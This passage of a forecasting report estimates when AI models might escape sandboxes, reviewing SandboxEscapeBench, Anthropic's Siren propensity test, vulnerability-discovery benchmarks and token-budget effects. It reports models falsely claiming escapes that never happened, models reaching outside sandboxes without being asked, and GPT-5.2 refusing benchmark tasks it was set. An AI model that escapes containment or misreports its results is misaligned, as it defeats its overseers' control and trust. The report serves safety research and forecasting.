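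### How far behind are open-weight models?

The growth curves follow the best models, which are nearly all closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it in whatever containment they like, so forecasting the first escape from any containment also requires estimating how soon open-weight models will reach the same level.

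The AI Security Institute measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between an open model's release and that of the earlier closed model it matches. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, from February, on the institute's individual hacking tasks, but only matched Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on its cyber ranges. The lag was four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The institute considers the cyber-range results weaker evidence because it has few ranges. Clark reports that Lyptus found a similar lag of 5.7 months for the earlier GLM-5.

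If horizons double every 4.7 months, open-weight models that lag the frontier by four to seven months have between about a third and just over half of its horizon. This gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the doubling time.

But testers can measure the lag only once an open-weight model has caught up with some closed one. GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from before the April jump. The institute said its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump, and if they don't, the lag will grow.

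The next Chinese model, Kimi K3, was released in July and had not caught up with the April models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps in AISI's April results, so Kimi K3 was roughly five months behind on this range.

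Kimi K3's lag was probably longer in writing exploits, the skill that matters more for escape. UK AISI and CAISI also ran the 41 tasks of ExploitBench. The most capable models achieved arbitrary code execution in 20 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. Kimi K3 still scored 32 percent overall because the benchmark gives credit for partial progress, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2.

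## What do direct tests of sandbox escape show?

The growth curves come from general hacking tasks, so a forecaster must still estimate how hard an escape is compared with those tasks. Few tests measure escape directly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, puts six papers in this category, but some test something slightly different. RedCode, for example, tests whether agents will write or run risky code, and SandboxEval tests for security gaps in the software that testers use. The main test of whether a model can escape a container is SandboxEscapeBench, built by Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and AISI. AISI announced it on 23 March 2026.

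### The tasks

Each of the 18 tasks puts a model in a container with a planted, publicly documented weakness. Four tasks involve the software that manages groups of containers, eight involve the software that runs each container, and six involve the host machine and its kernel. Ten use catalogued flaws dating from 2016 to 2024, and the other eight use unsafe settings or excessive permissions.

The model can run commands in the container, usually with full administrative rights. It can reach the internet but has no search tool. The testers tell it that it has to escape, but not which weakness they planted. To succeed, it must read a flag from a file on the host, which is itself a virtual machine that provides a second layer of isolation. The grading program accepts only an exact copy of the flag, which is useful because some models report escapes that never happened. DeepSeek-R1 did so in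 87 percent of the failed attempts that the team analysed for false claims.

A security expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5. A grade 1 task should take a professional with experience of container escapes less than ten minutes, and a grade 5 task one to two hours. These estimates assume that the professional can look things up and takes a fairly direct route. Two other experts graded the tasks independently, and no two experts' grades for the same task differed by more than two.

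The benchmark's ceiling is low. Its hardest tasks would take an expert two hours at most, while the longest task in AISI's general hacking suite takes 12 hours. The grades also don't follow the time estimates closely, since three of the seven grade 3 tasks have the same estimate as the grade 5 tasks.

### The first results

Marchand and colleagues first tested nine models, with five attempts at each task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GPT-5 succeeded in 50 percent of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 percent. Among smaller models, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 18 percent and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B in 16 percent. On grade 3 tasks, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each succeeded 40 percent of the time. No model solved a task at grade 4 or 5.

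Opus 4.5 escaped in about half of its attempts, but its success depended strongly on the difficulty of the task. Its percentages work out to 44 successes in 90 attempts, including 14 successes at grade 3. It failed every attempt at the five hardest tasks, at grades 4 and 5, so the other 30 successes must have come from the six tasks at grades 1 and 2. It attempted those tasks 30 times in total, which means it escaped every time. Its overall score therefore depends heavily on the mix of tasks. If the benchmark had twice as many tasks at grades 4 and 5, and Opus 4.5 had failed those too, it would have scored 38 percent without being any less capable.

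Its zero success rate at the top two grades also gives only limited reassurance, because a model with an 11 percent chance of success on each attempt would still fail 25 times in a row about one time in 20. Even a much smaller chance would matter to a developer that runs a model in millions of containers.

GPT-5.2 came out after GPT-5 but succeeded in only 27 percent of its attempts. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent, though they had no access to training details. Refusals probably explain at least part of the drop. GPT-5.2 refused four of the 18 tasks in its first reply, and about 46 percent of its attempts contained a refusal at some point, often with a request for authorisation. When it failed, it had also usually given up early.

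### Escape routes that nobody planted

While the team was developing the benchmark, models found four unintended ways to reach the flag. Two relied on how the team had set up the outer virtual machine. In the other two, the model used a documented flaw other than the intended one in the same outdated software. Opus 4.5 found one of these, even though the testers had left a ready-made exploit for the intended flaw within its reach. The team closed all four routes and then checked the records of successful escapes for others.

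These accidents resemble a real escape more closely than the official tasks do, because the testers hadn't arranged for the model to succeed. But according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, every successful breakout used an already disclosed vulnerability. The testers didn't know that their own set-up was exposed to it.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that a test environment must be more secure than the target inside it. Otherwise, an agent may find it easier to break out of the container and read the answer than to discover a subtle flaw in well-checked software. SandboxEscapeBench's designers were security specialists building a test of containment, and they still left four gaps. Developers who set up containers in a hurry probably leave more.

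### Saturation within months

Soon after releasing the benchmark, Marchand and colleagues tested newer models. Claude Mythos Preview solved each of the 18 tasks at least once in five attempts, and they concluded that it had saturated the benchmark. They report a score of 56 percent for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released on 24 November 2025, less than five months before it announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026.

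It is unclear what the 56 percent for Opus 4.5 measures. Marchand and colleagues describe it as the share of attempts that succeeded, but their original results put that share at 49 percent. It would match 10 of the 18 tasks being solved at least once, and in that case the comparison with Mythos Preview's 100 percent is fair. If it is a share of attempts, the matching figure for Mythos Preview is 84 percent, because 14 of its 90 attempts failed.

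A model with a 40 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. A model can therefore solve every task at least once and still fail quite often.

The table uses the share of attempts throughout. The figures for the four newer models are calculated from their numbers of failures.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts | Failed attempts that ended in a crash |
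|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% | None reported |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% | None reported |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% | None reported |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% | None reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% | 15 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% | 20 of 31 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% | 19 of 30 |
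| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% | 14 of 14 |

The newer models also had 40 times as many tokens. Success on this benchmark rises with the token limit, so some of the gain from 49 to 84 percent may come from the larger budget. The budget can't explain Mythos Preview's lead over the other three newer models, which had the same limit. That lead is 17 to 20 percentage points. (Server errors ended 11 of GPT-5.4 Pro's attempts, so its figure is less certain.)

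Scores on SandboxEscapeBench and Cybench suggest that escape from containers with known weaknesses improved about as fast as general hacking. SandboxEscapeBench scores rose from 49 to 84 percent in four and a half months, or about eight points a month, with some help from the extra tokens. On Cybench, Anthropic's models went from 35.9 to 76.5 percent in about six months, or nearly seven points a month. Marchand and colleagues contrast the fast saturation of SandboxEscapeBench with Cybench, where scores took about 18 months to rise from roughly 10 to 82 percent. But the first models tested on SandboxEscapeBench already succeeded half the time, so it recorded only the later part of the rise.

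### Crashed sandboxes

In all 14 of its failed attempts, Mythos Preview made the sandbox unresponsive while trying an exploit and could no longer run useful commands. This also happened in about half to two thirds of the other named models' failures. Of the 75 total crashes, 18 took down the outer virtual machine, and the other 57 affected only the container or the software around it.

The first round of tests had no such crashes. Marchand and colleagues think weaker models on shorter runs rarely reached the complex exploits that cause them.

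They count a crash as a failure because, in real use, it would attract attention and stop the agent from doing anything more. That seems right for a monitored system, but if nobody is watching, software may restart the container and let the model try again, so a crash would do little to stop it.

Without the crashed attempts, Mythos Preview would score 100 percent, Opus 4.6 84 percent and GPT-5.5 77 percent. These figures are probably too high, since crashes seem more likely on hard tasks, and some of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Still, Mythos Preview escaped every time the sandbox worked, so the benchmark can't show how much harder to escape a container would have to be to stop it.

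### What the benchmark leaves out

The biggest omission is that no task requires a model to discover a new flaw. Every task has a known solution. AISI says that it limited the public release to known kinds of weakness for security and "evaluation integrity", and that it keeps a private test set for its own use.

Careful configuration and timely patching would remove all 18 weaknesses, so a model that escapes every container in the benchmark may still be unable to escape a well-maintained one.

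The benchmark also excludes escape from the virtual machine itself, attacks on hardware and attempts to persuade the people in charge. According to *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), AI agents have already found new bugs in virtual machines.

Nobody monitors the model during an attempt, and it doesn't need to be stealthy. Marchand and colleagues warn against reading their results as the "end-to-end compromise likelihood in defended production environments". But their agent software was fairly simple, and they think web search, lasting memory or better planning tools might raise the scores.

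### Models that nobody told to escape

Unlike SandboxEscapeBench, which measures capability, a newer test from Anthropic measures models' propensity to escape. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine work in deliberately weakened sandboxes, where something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases.

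*Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Siren combines 26 sandboxes, some of them virtual machines, with different jobs and pressures to make more than 1,700 scenarios. Nobody tells the model that it may leave. The newest models reached outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios. In only 0.6 to 1.6 percent, they used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, compared with 25.8 percent for the older Claude Mythos 5.

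Every model became 68 to 96 percent less likely to reach outside the sandbox when the prompt named the type of sandbox and listed six rules about its boundary. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate of reaching outside by at most six percentage points. A forecast based on hacking skill alone would miss the effect of the prompt, since the rules don't change the model's ability.

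Multiplying Siren's rates by SandboxEscapeBench's would not give a valid probability of escape. Siren's scenarios are deliberately tempting, and Anthropic says they don't measure how often escapes happen in real use. A model that takes a convenient way out during routine work also might not spend hours building a difficult exploit to escape.

### Comparison with general hacking tests

In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) also used general tests, and they call Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits a "step-change" over earlier models. This makes its first place on SandboxEscapeBench unsurprising, though the size of its lead may depend on which checkpoint was tested.

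On ExploitGym, where models turn a flaw into a working exploit, Opus 4.6 solved 15 tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 120. On SandboxEscapeBench, the two models scored almost the same. The benchmarks had different time and token limits, but the most likely reason for the smaller gap is that every weakness in SandboxEscapeBench has a public exploit, while many of ExploitGym's flaws have none. A model can apparently be poor at building new exploits and still escape a badly maintained container most of the time. A forecaster who relied on ExploitGym would have expected such escapes to come later than they did.

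Time horizons predict escape success better, at least on average. Lyptus put Opus 4.6's 50 percent horizon at 3.2 hours. With that horizon, the slope from the earlier worked example (β = 0.6), and the midpoint of each task's estimated time range, METR's curve predicts that Opus 4.6 would have a success rate of about 79 percent on SandboxEscapeBench. Its actual rate was 66 percent, or 84 percent excluding the crashes. This check is rough because Lyptus allowed far fewer tokens, but it suggests that escape through known weaknesses is about as hard as other hacking tasks of the same length.

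The curve does much worse at separating easy tasks from hard ones. With the same slope, a model that succeeds 90 percent of the time on ten-minute tasks should succeed 57 percent of the time on 90-minute tasks. Opus 4.5 succeeded in all 30 attempts at tasks of up to half an hour, but in none of its 25 attempts at tasks of half an hour to two hours. Whether a model can carry out a particular kind of exploit seems to matter more than how long the work would take a person.

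## Do the benchmarks test the discovery of unknown flaws?

Very few hacking benchmarks test whether a model can find a flaw that nobody has reported, which it would have to do to escape through an unknown flaw. Most use flaws taken from public records or planted by the benchmark's designers. There is now plenty of evidence that models can find new flaws in real software, but it consists mainly of counts of flaws found, which are harder to turn into a forecast than benchmark scores.

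### Three tasks behind one score

Hacking scores often combine three tasks. Recognition means noticing that a known kind of flaw is present. Exploitation means turning a flaw into a working attack after someone has pointed it out. Discovery means finding a flaw that nobody has reported.

In the village-library example, suppose the tester planted a mistake that many real websites have made. A model that spots it shows recognition. If the prompt describes the mistake, the model only has to exploit it. Discovery would mean finding a mistake in the site's web server software that neither the tester nor the software's maintainers know about.

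*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, February 2026) sorted the widely used benchmarks by the ability they test and noted that none covered finding flaws in a whole software project. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced one that does, built from 920 past flaws in 139 projects. The model receives an old version of the code without a description of the flaw. It has to make the program crash, then write a patch that stops the crash without breaking anything else. Any flaw counts, including one the testers didn't have in mind.

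| Test | What the model receives | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Starter files and a goal | Recognise a flaw and exploit it |
| SandboxEscapeBench | A container with a planted weakness | Recognise the weakness and exploit it |
| CVE-Bench, no description | A web application with a published flaw | Recognise a flaw and exploit it |
| CVE-Bench, with description | The same, plus a summary of the flaw | Exploit the flaw |
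| ExploitGym | A description and an input that triggers the flaw | Exploit the flaw |
| CyberGym, main setting | Source code and a description | Trigger the flaw |
| CyberGym-E2E | Source code of an old version | Find any flaw, trigger it and repair it |
| FrontierCyber | Current software | Discover new flaws and exploit them |

A fixed test set can hardly test the discovery of unknown flaws. Testers have to know a flaw to check answers against a solution, and once they know it, they are expected to report it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the convention is for the finder to publish a new flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. A flaw in the test set would therefore become public within a few months, unless the testers kept it secret and left the software's users exposed.

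The nearest substitute for an unknown flaw is one published after the model's training data ended, which is new to the model. On CyberGym-E2E, Claude Opus 4.5 did about as well on these (18.8 percent) as on older flaws (19.4 percent), so memory probably explains little of its score. But every flaw in that benchmark comes from the records of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source programs automatically, so an automated tool could find each one. The benchmark's testers also knew that each program contained at least one flaw. Well-maintained containment software may have gone through years of the same automated testing, and its remaining flaws would be the ones that testing missed.

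### Results with and without help

If discovery is the hard part, models should do much worse when nobody tells them where the flaw is. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which tested three agent programs with GPT-4o on 40 web applications, seems to show only a small difference. With five attempts, the best agent exploited about 13 percent of the applications when it had a description of the flaw and, according to Marchand and colleagues, 10 percent when it did not, a difference of one application.

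Faults in the benchmark affected scores far more than the description of the flaw did. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists an audit that estimated one score with a description at about 57.5 percent before the benchmark was repaired and 12.5 percent afterward. One of the three agents, AutoGPT, even did better without the description. Zhu and colleagues found from its logs that, without one, it was free to look for an easier flaw than the one described.

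The effect is clearer in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), which has more tasks. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.4 percent of the flaws when given a description and 3.5 percent without one. The gap was smaller for the 142 flaws published after the model's training data ended, of which it reproduced eight with a description and five without. Both comparisons probably exaggerate how hard it is to find a flaw, because the model got no credit for finding one other than the target.

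Marchand and colleagues ran a similar experiment on SandboxEscapeBench, using hints that revealed the planted weakness. Below 100,000 tokens, the hints greatly helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. With larger budgets, they roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 learned useful information about its environment by exploring without hints, and that a hint may have narrowed its search too soon. Alternatively, given enough tokens, GPT-5 may usually have recognised the weakness without a hint but failed to exploit it. Either way, a forecaster can't correct for missing hints by taking the same percentage off every model's score. All the weaknesses were publicly documented, so this experiment also tested recognition rather than the discovery of unknown flaws.

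The largest gap is in CyberGym-E2E. Opus 4.5 repaired 82.3 percent of the flaws when given a crashing input and the crash report, but succeeded in 19.2 percent of tasks when it had to find a flaw first. It produced a crash in only 24.9 percent of tasks, so most failures came at the start. Producing a crash requires both finding a flaw and triggering it, so the result doesn't show how much of the difficulty lies in discovery. Over half of Opus 4.5's runs also hit the limit of $10 per task, and without the limit it reached 34.1 percent.

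The gap is much smaller for newer models. GPT-5.4 repaired 87.1 percent of flaws with help and completed 65.9 percent of tasks without it. Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months after Opus 4.5, completed 62.6 percent without the spending limit. The comparison is inexact because the newer models attempted 920 tasks and the older ones 615. A growth curve based on repair scores would have shown almost no progress between the two Opus models, even though their success at finding, triggering and repairing a flaw nearly doubled. Tests that supply the flaw may therefore understate how fast models are getting better at escaping through unknown flaws.

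About two thirds of GPT-5.4's successes involved a flaw other than the intended one. Shi and colleagues point out that programs often contain several flaws, and that a single mistake can show up in different ways. This makes finding any flaw easier than finding a particular one. But as in CyberGym, these flaws only had to cause a crash, which falls well short of an escape.

### New flaws found by accident and on purpose

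Agents tested on CyberGym also discovered some unknown flaws. While trying to reproduce known flaws, they wrote 759 inputs that crashed the repaired versions of programs, which meant the crashes had another cause. The researchers tried these inputs on the latest versions, where 35 still caused a crash. After removing duplicates, they had nine unknown flaws, which had existed for at least 969 days on average.

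Wang and colleagues then searched deliberately for new flaws. They had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 examine the current versions of 431 open-source projects, containing 1,748 programs, without any hints. GPT-4.1 found seven unknown flaws and GPT-5 found 22, or roughly one for every 79 programs. Four of the flaws were found by both models. GPT-5 had also scored higher on CyberGym, and Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that the benchmark's scores are a reliable guide to real-world ability. This is weak evidence, because two models would come out in the same order half the time by chance.

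The 18 unplanted flaws from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge amount to about one per three million lines of code searched.

In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), GPT-5.5 found an unknown flaw in a popular program for building AI workflows. Agents in that study also reported real flaws that were missing from the testers' list but already public, so someone has to check whether an unexpected finding is new. Most agents did substantially better once they were told which web addresses were vulnerable. ARTEMIS also had trouble noticing flaws on the university network.

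### Discovery in widely used software

In an early case from 2024, Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database program. This proved that such discovery was possible, but a single flaw is little evidence of how often an agent would succeed.

On 7 April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, in which companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft use Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

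By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and published more detailed figures for them. The table covers flaws that Mythos Preview initially rated high or critical, but the last two rows use later human ratings where available.

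| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Reported by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Human reviewers, mostly at six outside security firms, had confirmed 90.6 percent of the flaws they assessed, which makes a large number of false alarms unlikely. But the firms had assessed less than a third of the total, so the figure of 6,202 is still mainly the model's own estimate.

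*Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, calls it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. It also criticises Anthropic for withholding details and rejects the claim that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic says the number of patches was low because most of the 90-day period remained, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and others had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up. These reasons are plausible, and a missing patch doesn't make a confirmed flaw less real. The lack of detail is a bigger problem for forecasting, because outsiders can't judge how hard the flaws were to find.

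### From counts to a success rate

Forecasting escape requires knowing how often a model searches for a flaw and finds none. Anthropic's update doesn't give the number of attempts, the tokens used or the amount of human help. The 6,202 reports could have come from a few thousand runs that each used little compute or from millions that each used a lot, and these two cases would imply very different chances that one model in one sandbox finds a way out.

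The total number of flaws is unknown too, although the overlap between two searches gives a rough estimate. GPT-5 found four of the seven flaws that GPT-4.1 found in the CyberGym search. If those seven were a random sample, GPT-5 found about 57 percent of all the flaws, and its 22 imply a total of about 39. In practice both models would tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low. It was probably far too low, since Mythos Preview later reported 23,019 flaws of all severities in a little over twice as many projects. (The CyberGym search counted only flaws that cause certain kinds of crash, so the two totals aren't strictly comparable.)

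Much of the software in these counts also has little to do with containment. Operating systems are an important exception, but even a severe operating system flaw may be in a part that a program inside a locked-down container can't reach. Published totals sort flaws by severity, so we can't tell from them how many would let a model out. Companies searching their own products have the complete source code, which a model in a sandbox might not have.

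### An unknown flaw on the human scale

No published benchmark records how long an expert would take to find and exploit an unknown flaw in a containment system, so a forecaster has to rely on indirect evidence.

Experts spend hours on flaws that are already known. Wang and colleagues cite research in which experts needed about five hours to reproduce a flaw from a public report. Zhu and colleagues spent 5 to 24 person-hours on each CVE-Bench flaw, including time to set up the application.

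New flaws take longer to exploit. The best data come from a 2017 RAND study of 207 exploits that a private research group built between 2002 and 2016. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon's slides on the study, reports that the group finished over 70 percent of them within 31 days, and that the median was 22 days. If one person worked on an exploit full-time, 22 days would be about 126 working hours. That is more than ten times as long as the longest task in AISI's hacking suite, and a little over five doublings above the 3.2-hour horizon that Lyptus measured for Opus 4.6.

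Those 22 days don't include the search, because the count started when the group found the flaw. If the search took ten times as long as the exploit, the whole job would be another three and a half doublings away. RAND adds that a researcher can easily spend a month setting up the software before starting to look for flaws. Consultants who work at a client's site avoid this setup, and one company told RAND that its consultants found more unknown flaws than its research staff did. A model in a sandbox is more like a consultant than a researcher, because the system it would have to break is already running.

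The group's times may also be too short for an ordinary professional. RAND estimated that there were between 300 and 3,000 researchers at the top level worldwide, and the study timed only exploits that the group completed. Some 76 of the exploits were "local", meaning the attacker already has some access to the machine, as a model in a sandbox does. Ablon found no statistically significant difference in development time between kinds of flaw, probably because there was too little data. The slides also warn that virtual machines are not necessarily effective protection, but give no separate times for exploits against them.

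The study's best-known finding is that flaws stayed unknown for an average of 6.9 years. A quarter became public within about 18 months, and a quarter stayed unknown for more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, other people found and published 5.7 percent of the flaws the group was holding.

The 6.9 years is not the time needed to find a flaw. Ablon gives two possible explanations for why flaws last so long, and they have opposite implications for escape. Flaws may be so common that two searchers rarely find the same one, in which case a capable model should find one fairly soon. Or they may be rare and hard to find, in which case a model could search for a very long time. Mythos Preview's results favour the first explanation for ordinary open-source software, but the second could still be true of a small, carefully checked program that runs virtual machines.

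Bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of flaws, don't settle the matter either. *ExploitBench* (2026) cites a Google programme that pays $10,000 for the first valid exploit of each flaw in a deployed version of its browser's JavaScript engine. At $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues gave for a professional, this would buy about 167 hours of work. At $250 an hour, closer to the pay RAND reports for top researchers, it would buy 40. The programme also accepts flaws that are already public, so it rewards people for exploiting a flaw, not necessarily for discovering it. Prices for unknown flaws depend on scarcity and on what a buyer hopes to do with them, as well as on labour, so they are a poor substitute for timing people.

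### The rising cost of further flaws

Even a good estimate for one flaw wouldn't apply to the next, because searchers tend to find the easy flaws first. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) measured this effect for fuzzing, the automated testing method behind OSS-Fuzz. Fuzzing feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. Böhme and Falk ran two fuzzing tools on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time.

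They found that twice as many machines will find the same flaws in half the time. Finding additional flaws in the same amount of time is much more expensive, and the cost grows exponentially. As a simple formula,

flaws found = a + b × log₂(number of machines),

where a is the number that one machine finds and b is the number that each doubling adds. Suppose one machine finds ten flaws in a week and each doubling adds two. Finding 20 flaws in a week would take 32 machines, and finding 30 would take 1,024. Alastair Reid's *Fuzzing*, a summary of the paper, includes its comparison with collecting baseball cards, in which each new card is harder to get than the last.

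The result may partly carry over to models that read code. Böhme and Falk state it for the same fuzzer, whose inputs are partly random, so the chance of hitting a given flaw stays low however long it runs. A language model can work out from the code which input would trigger a flaw. Still, a single model's success rate also seems to rise with the logarithm of the amount spent on it. On CyberGym-E2E, each doubling of the budget between $1 and $10 added roughly four to six percentage points to GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate. Marchand and colleagues found a similar pattern for tokens. But these figures are averages over many tasks, not counts of further flaws in one program.

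The law works much less well when the model changes. GPT-5 found 18 flaws that GPT-4.1 had missed in the same 431 projects. Mozilla's tenfold increase came after it switched from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, in a browser that people had already tested heavily. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time, but a new model can evidently make it much easier to find flaws that the previous one struggled to find.

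The difficulty of escape therefore depends on which models the defenders have already used. Once they have searched a system with the best model available and patched what it found, finding each further flaw with the same model would probably take much more effort. A better model could make flaws easy to find again. Searching protects a system only once the flaws are patched, and Anthropic reported that severe flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average.

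## What changes when models get longer runs and more attempts?

A model's score on a hacking test depends on its token budget as well as its skill. In the village-library example, a model that needs three million tokens to reach the noticeboard scores 0 under a limit of two million and 1 under a limit of four million. Testers can also raise a score by allowing more attempts, telling the model whether its answer was right, or urging it to continue when it stops. A model doing a long job outside a test may have far more tokens than the testers allowed, so a forecast based on its test score can give too late a date for an escape.

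### Longer runs

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a joint study of token budgets that AISI and Irregular published in March 2026. Each organisation tested models released in or before November 2025 on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. No model can hold that much text in its working memory, so the software condensed earlier text during each run.

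The larger token budgets substantially improved the results of both older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more and made good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. Models failed about 8 percent of AISI's tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens but solved them with 50 million. The gains were roughly log-linear, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with two million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, or about five points per doubling. A run under the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the price would deter few developers or attackers. The samples were too small to give precise success rates, and AISI couldn't say how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the software around them.

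In June, a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), used results from ten models on 71 of AISI's CTF tasks and found that all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens. A model counted as still improving if its score rose by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, so some of the curves may have been nearly flat. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off at a low score and Claude Mythos Preview at a high one.

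The late successes suggest that newer models often recover from wrong steps. The constant-hazard model assumes that one wrong step ruins an attempt, in which case extra tokens would do little for a model that had already made one. AISI suggests in its July post that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, as it can by running an exploit. They made almost no difference on a set of medical questions, and raising the limit on one software benchmark from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points. In the CTF runs, the model also learned whether each flag it submitted was correct. This feedback is fairly realistic for escape, since a model can usually tell whether it has reached something it couldn't reach before.

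Marchand and colleagues found a similar pattern in SandboxEscapeBench, with roughly log-linear gains up to their original limit of 2.5 million tokens. Many attempts cost only about a dollar. With 100 million tokens, newer models kept improving at that rate on the easy tasks until they succeeded every time. Their success rates flattened on the harder tasks, but mostly because they crashed their sandboxes. The crashes typically came about a tenth of the way through the record of an attempt, so much of the budget may have gone unused. The flattening is therefore poor evidence that the models had reached the limit of their ability.

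The smooth line is also an average over many different weaknesses. A model's chance of exploiting a particular one may stay at zero up to some budget and then rise sharply. Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of successes at a given budget doesn't show that the model would fail to exploit a weakness with a larger one.

Models still fail some tasks at any practical budget. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tests whether models can break encryption methods, some of them scaled down. Raising the limit for Claude Mythos 5 from two hours to 16 increased the number of tasks it solved in the main group from 119 to 164. It solved 57 new tasks but failed 12 that it had solved under the shorter limit. The paper attributes those 12 losses to chance. If that is right, some of the gains were probably due to chance too. The paper concludes that the extra time let the model build and run its attacks but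 gave it no new ability in cryptanalysis. Many of the remaining failures involved attacks that needed too much computation, or full-strength methods that nobody knows how to break within the limit.

### Budgets and time horizons

Lyptus Research reran GPT-5.3 Codex with ten million tokens per task instead of two million. Its 50 percent horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder. AISI found similar effects at 80 percent reliability. The last column of the table is calculated from the others.

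| Study | Model | Success rate | Token limit | Horizon | Growth per doubling of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyptus | GPT-5.3 Codex | 50% | 2 million to 10 million | 3.1 to 10.5 hours | 1.7 times |
| AISI | One recent frontier model | 80% | 2.5 million to 50 million | About 40 minutes to 4 hours | 1.5 times |
| AISI | Frontier, summer 2026 | 80% | 2.5 million to 50 million | About 2 to 14 hours | 1.6 times |

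The increase in the Lyptus rerun equals 1.8 doublings of the horizon. Lyptus's trend is one doubling every 5.7 months, so changing one setting had the same effect as about ten months of progress. A forecast that started from the higher figure would predict an escape of any difficulty about ten months earlier.

Lyptus took the result as a sign that it was underestimating the rate of progress. Rerunning one model can't establish that, because a larger budget might lengthen every model's horizon by the same factor, which would leave the doubling time unchanged. AISI's finding that the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens is better evidence, since it compares several models at both token limits.

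Low token limits hold models back most on long tasks. For each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI found the fewest tokens any model had needed. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person would need, and was roughly five to ten times as high for a task ten times as long. No model completed "The Last Ones", which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

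Escape through an unknown flaw might need far more tokens. If a one-hour task takes three million tokens, then by AISI's rule the median exploit in RAND's study of unknown flaws, which took about 126 working hours, would take between 90 million and 380 million. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates to a task ten times as long as the longest in AISI's suite. If it is about right, today's models would all score zero on such a task with a limit of 50 million tokens, even if some of them could complete it with more.

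AISI's 2.5-million limit makes sense for tracking a trend, but the results are weak evidence that a model can't do something. In a note on measuring ability, METR (2026) similarly says that one number is enough if a score barely changes with spending, but that the measure has to account for spending if the score rises steeply with it.

### One long run or many short ones

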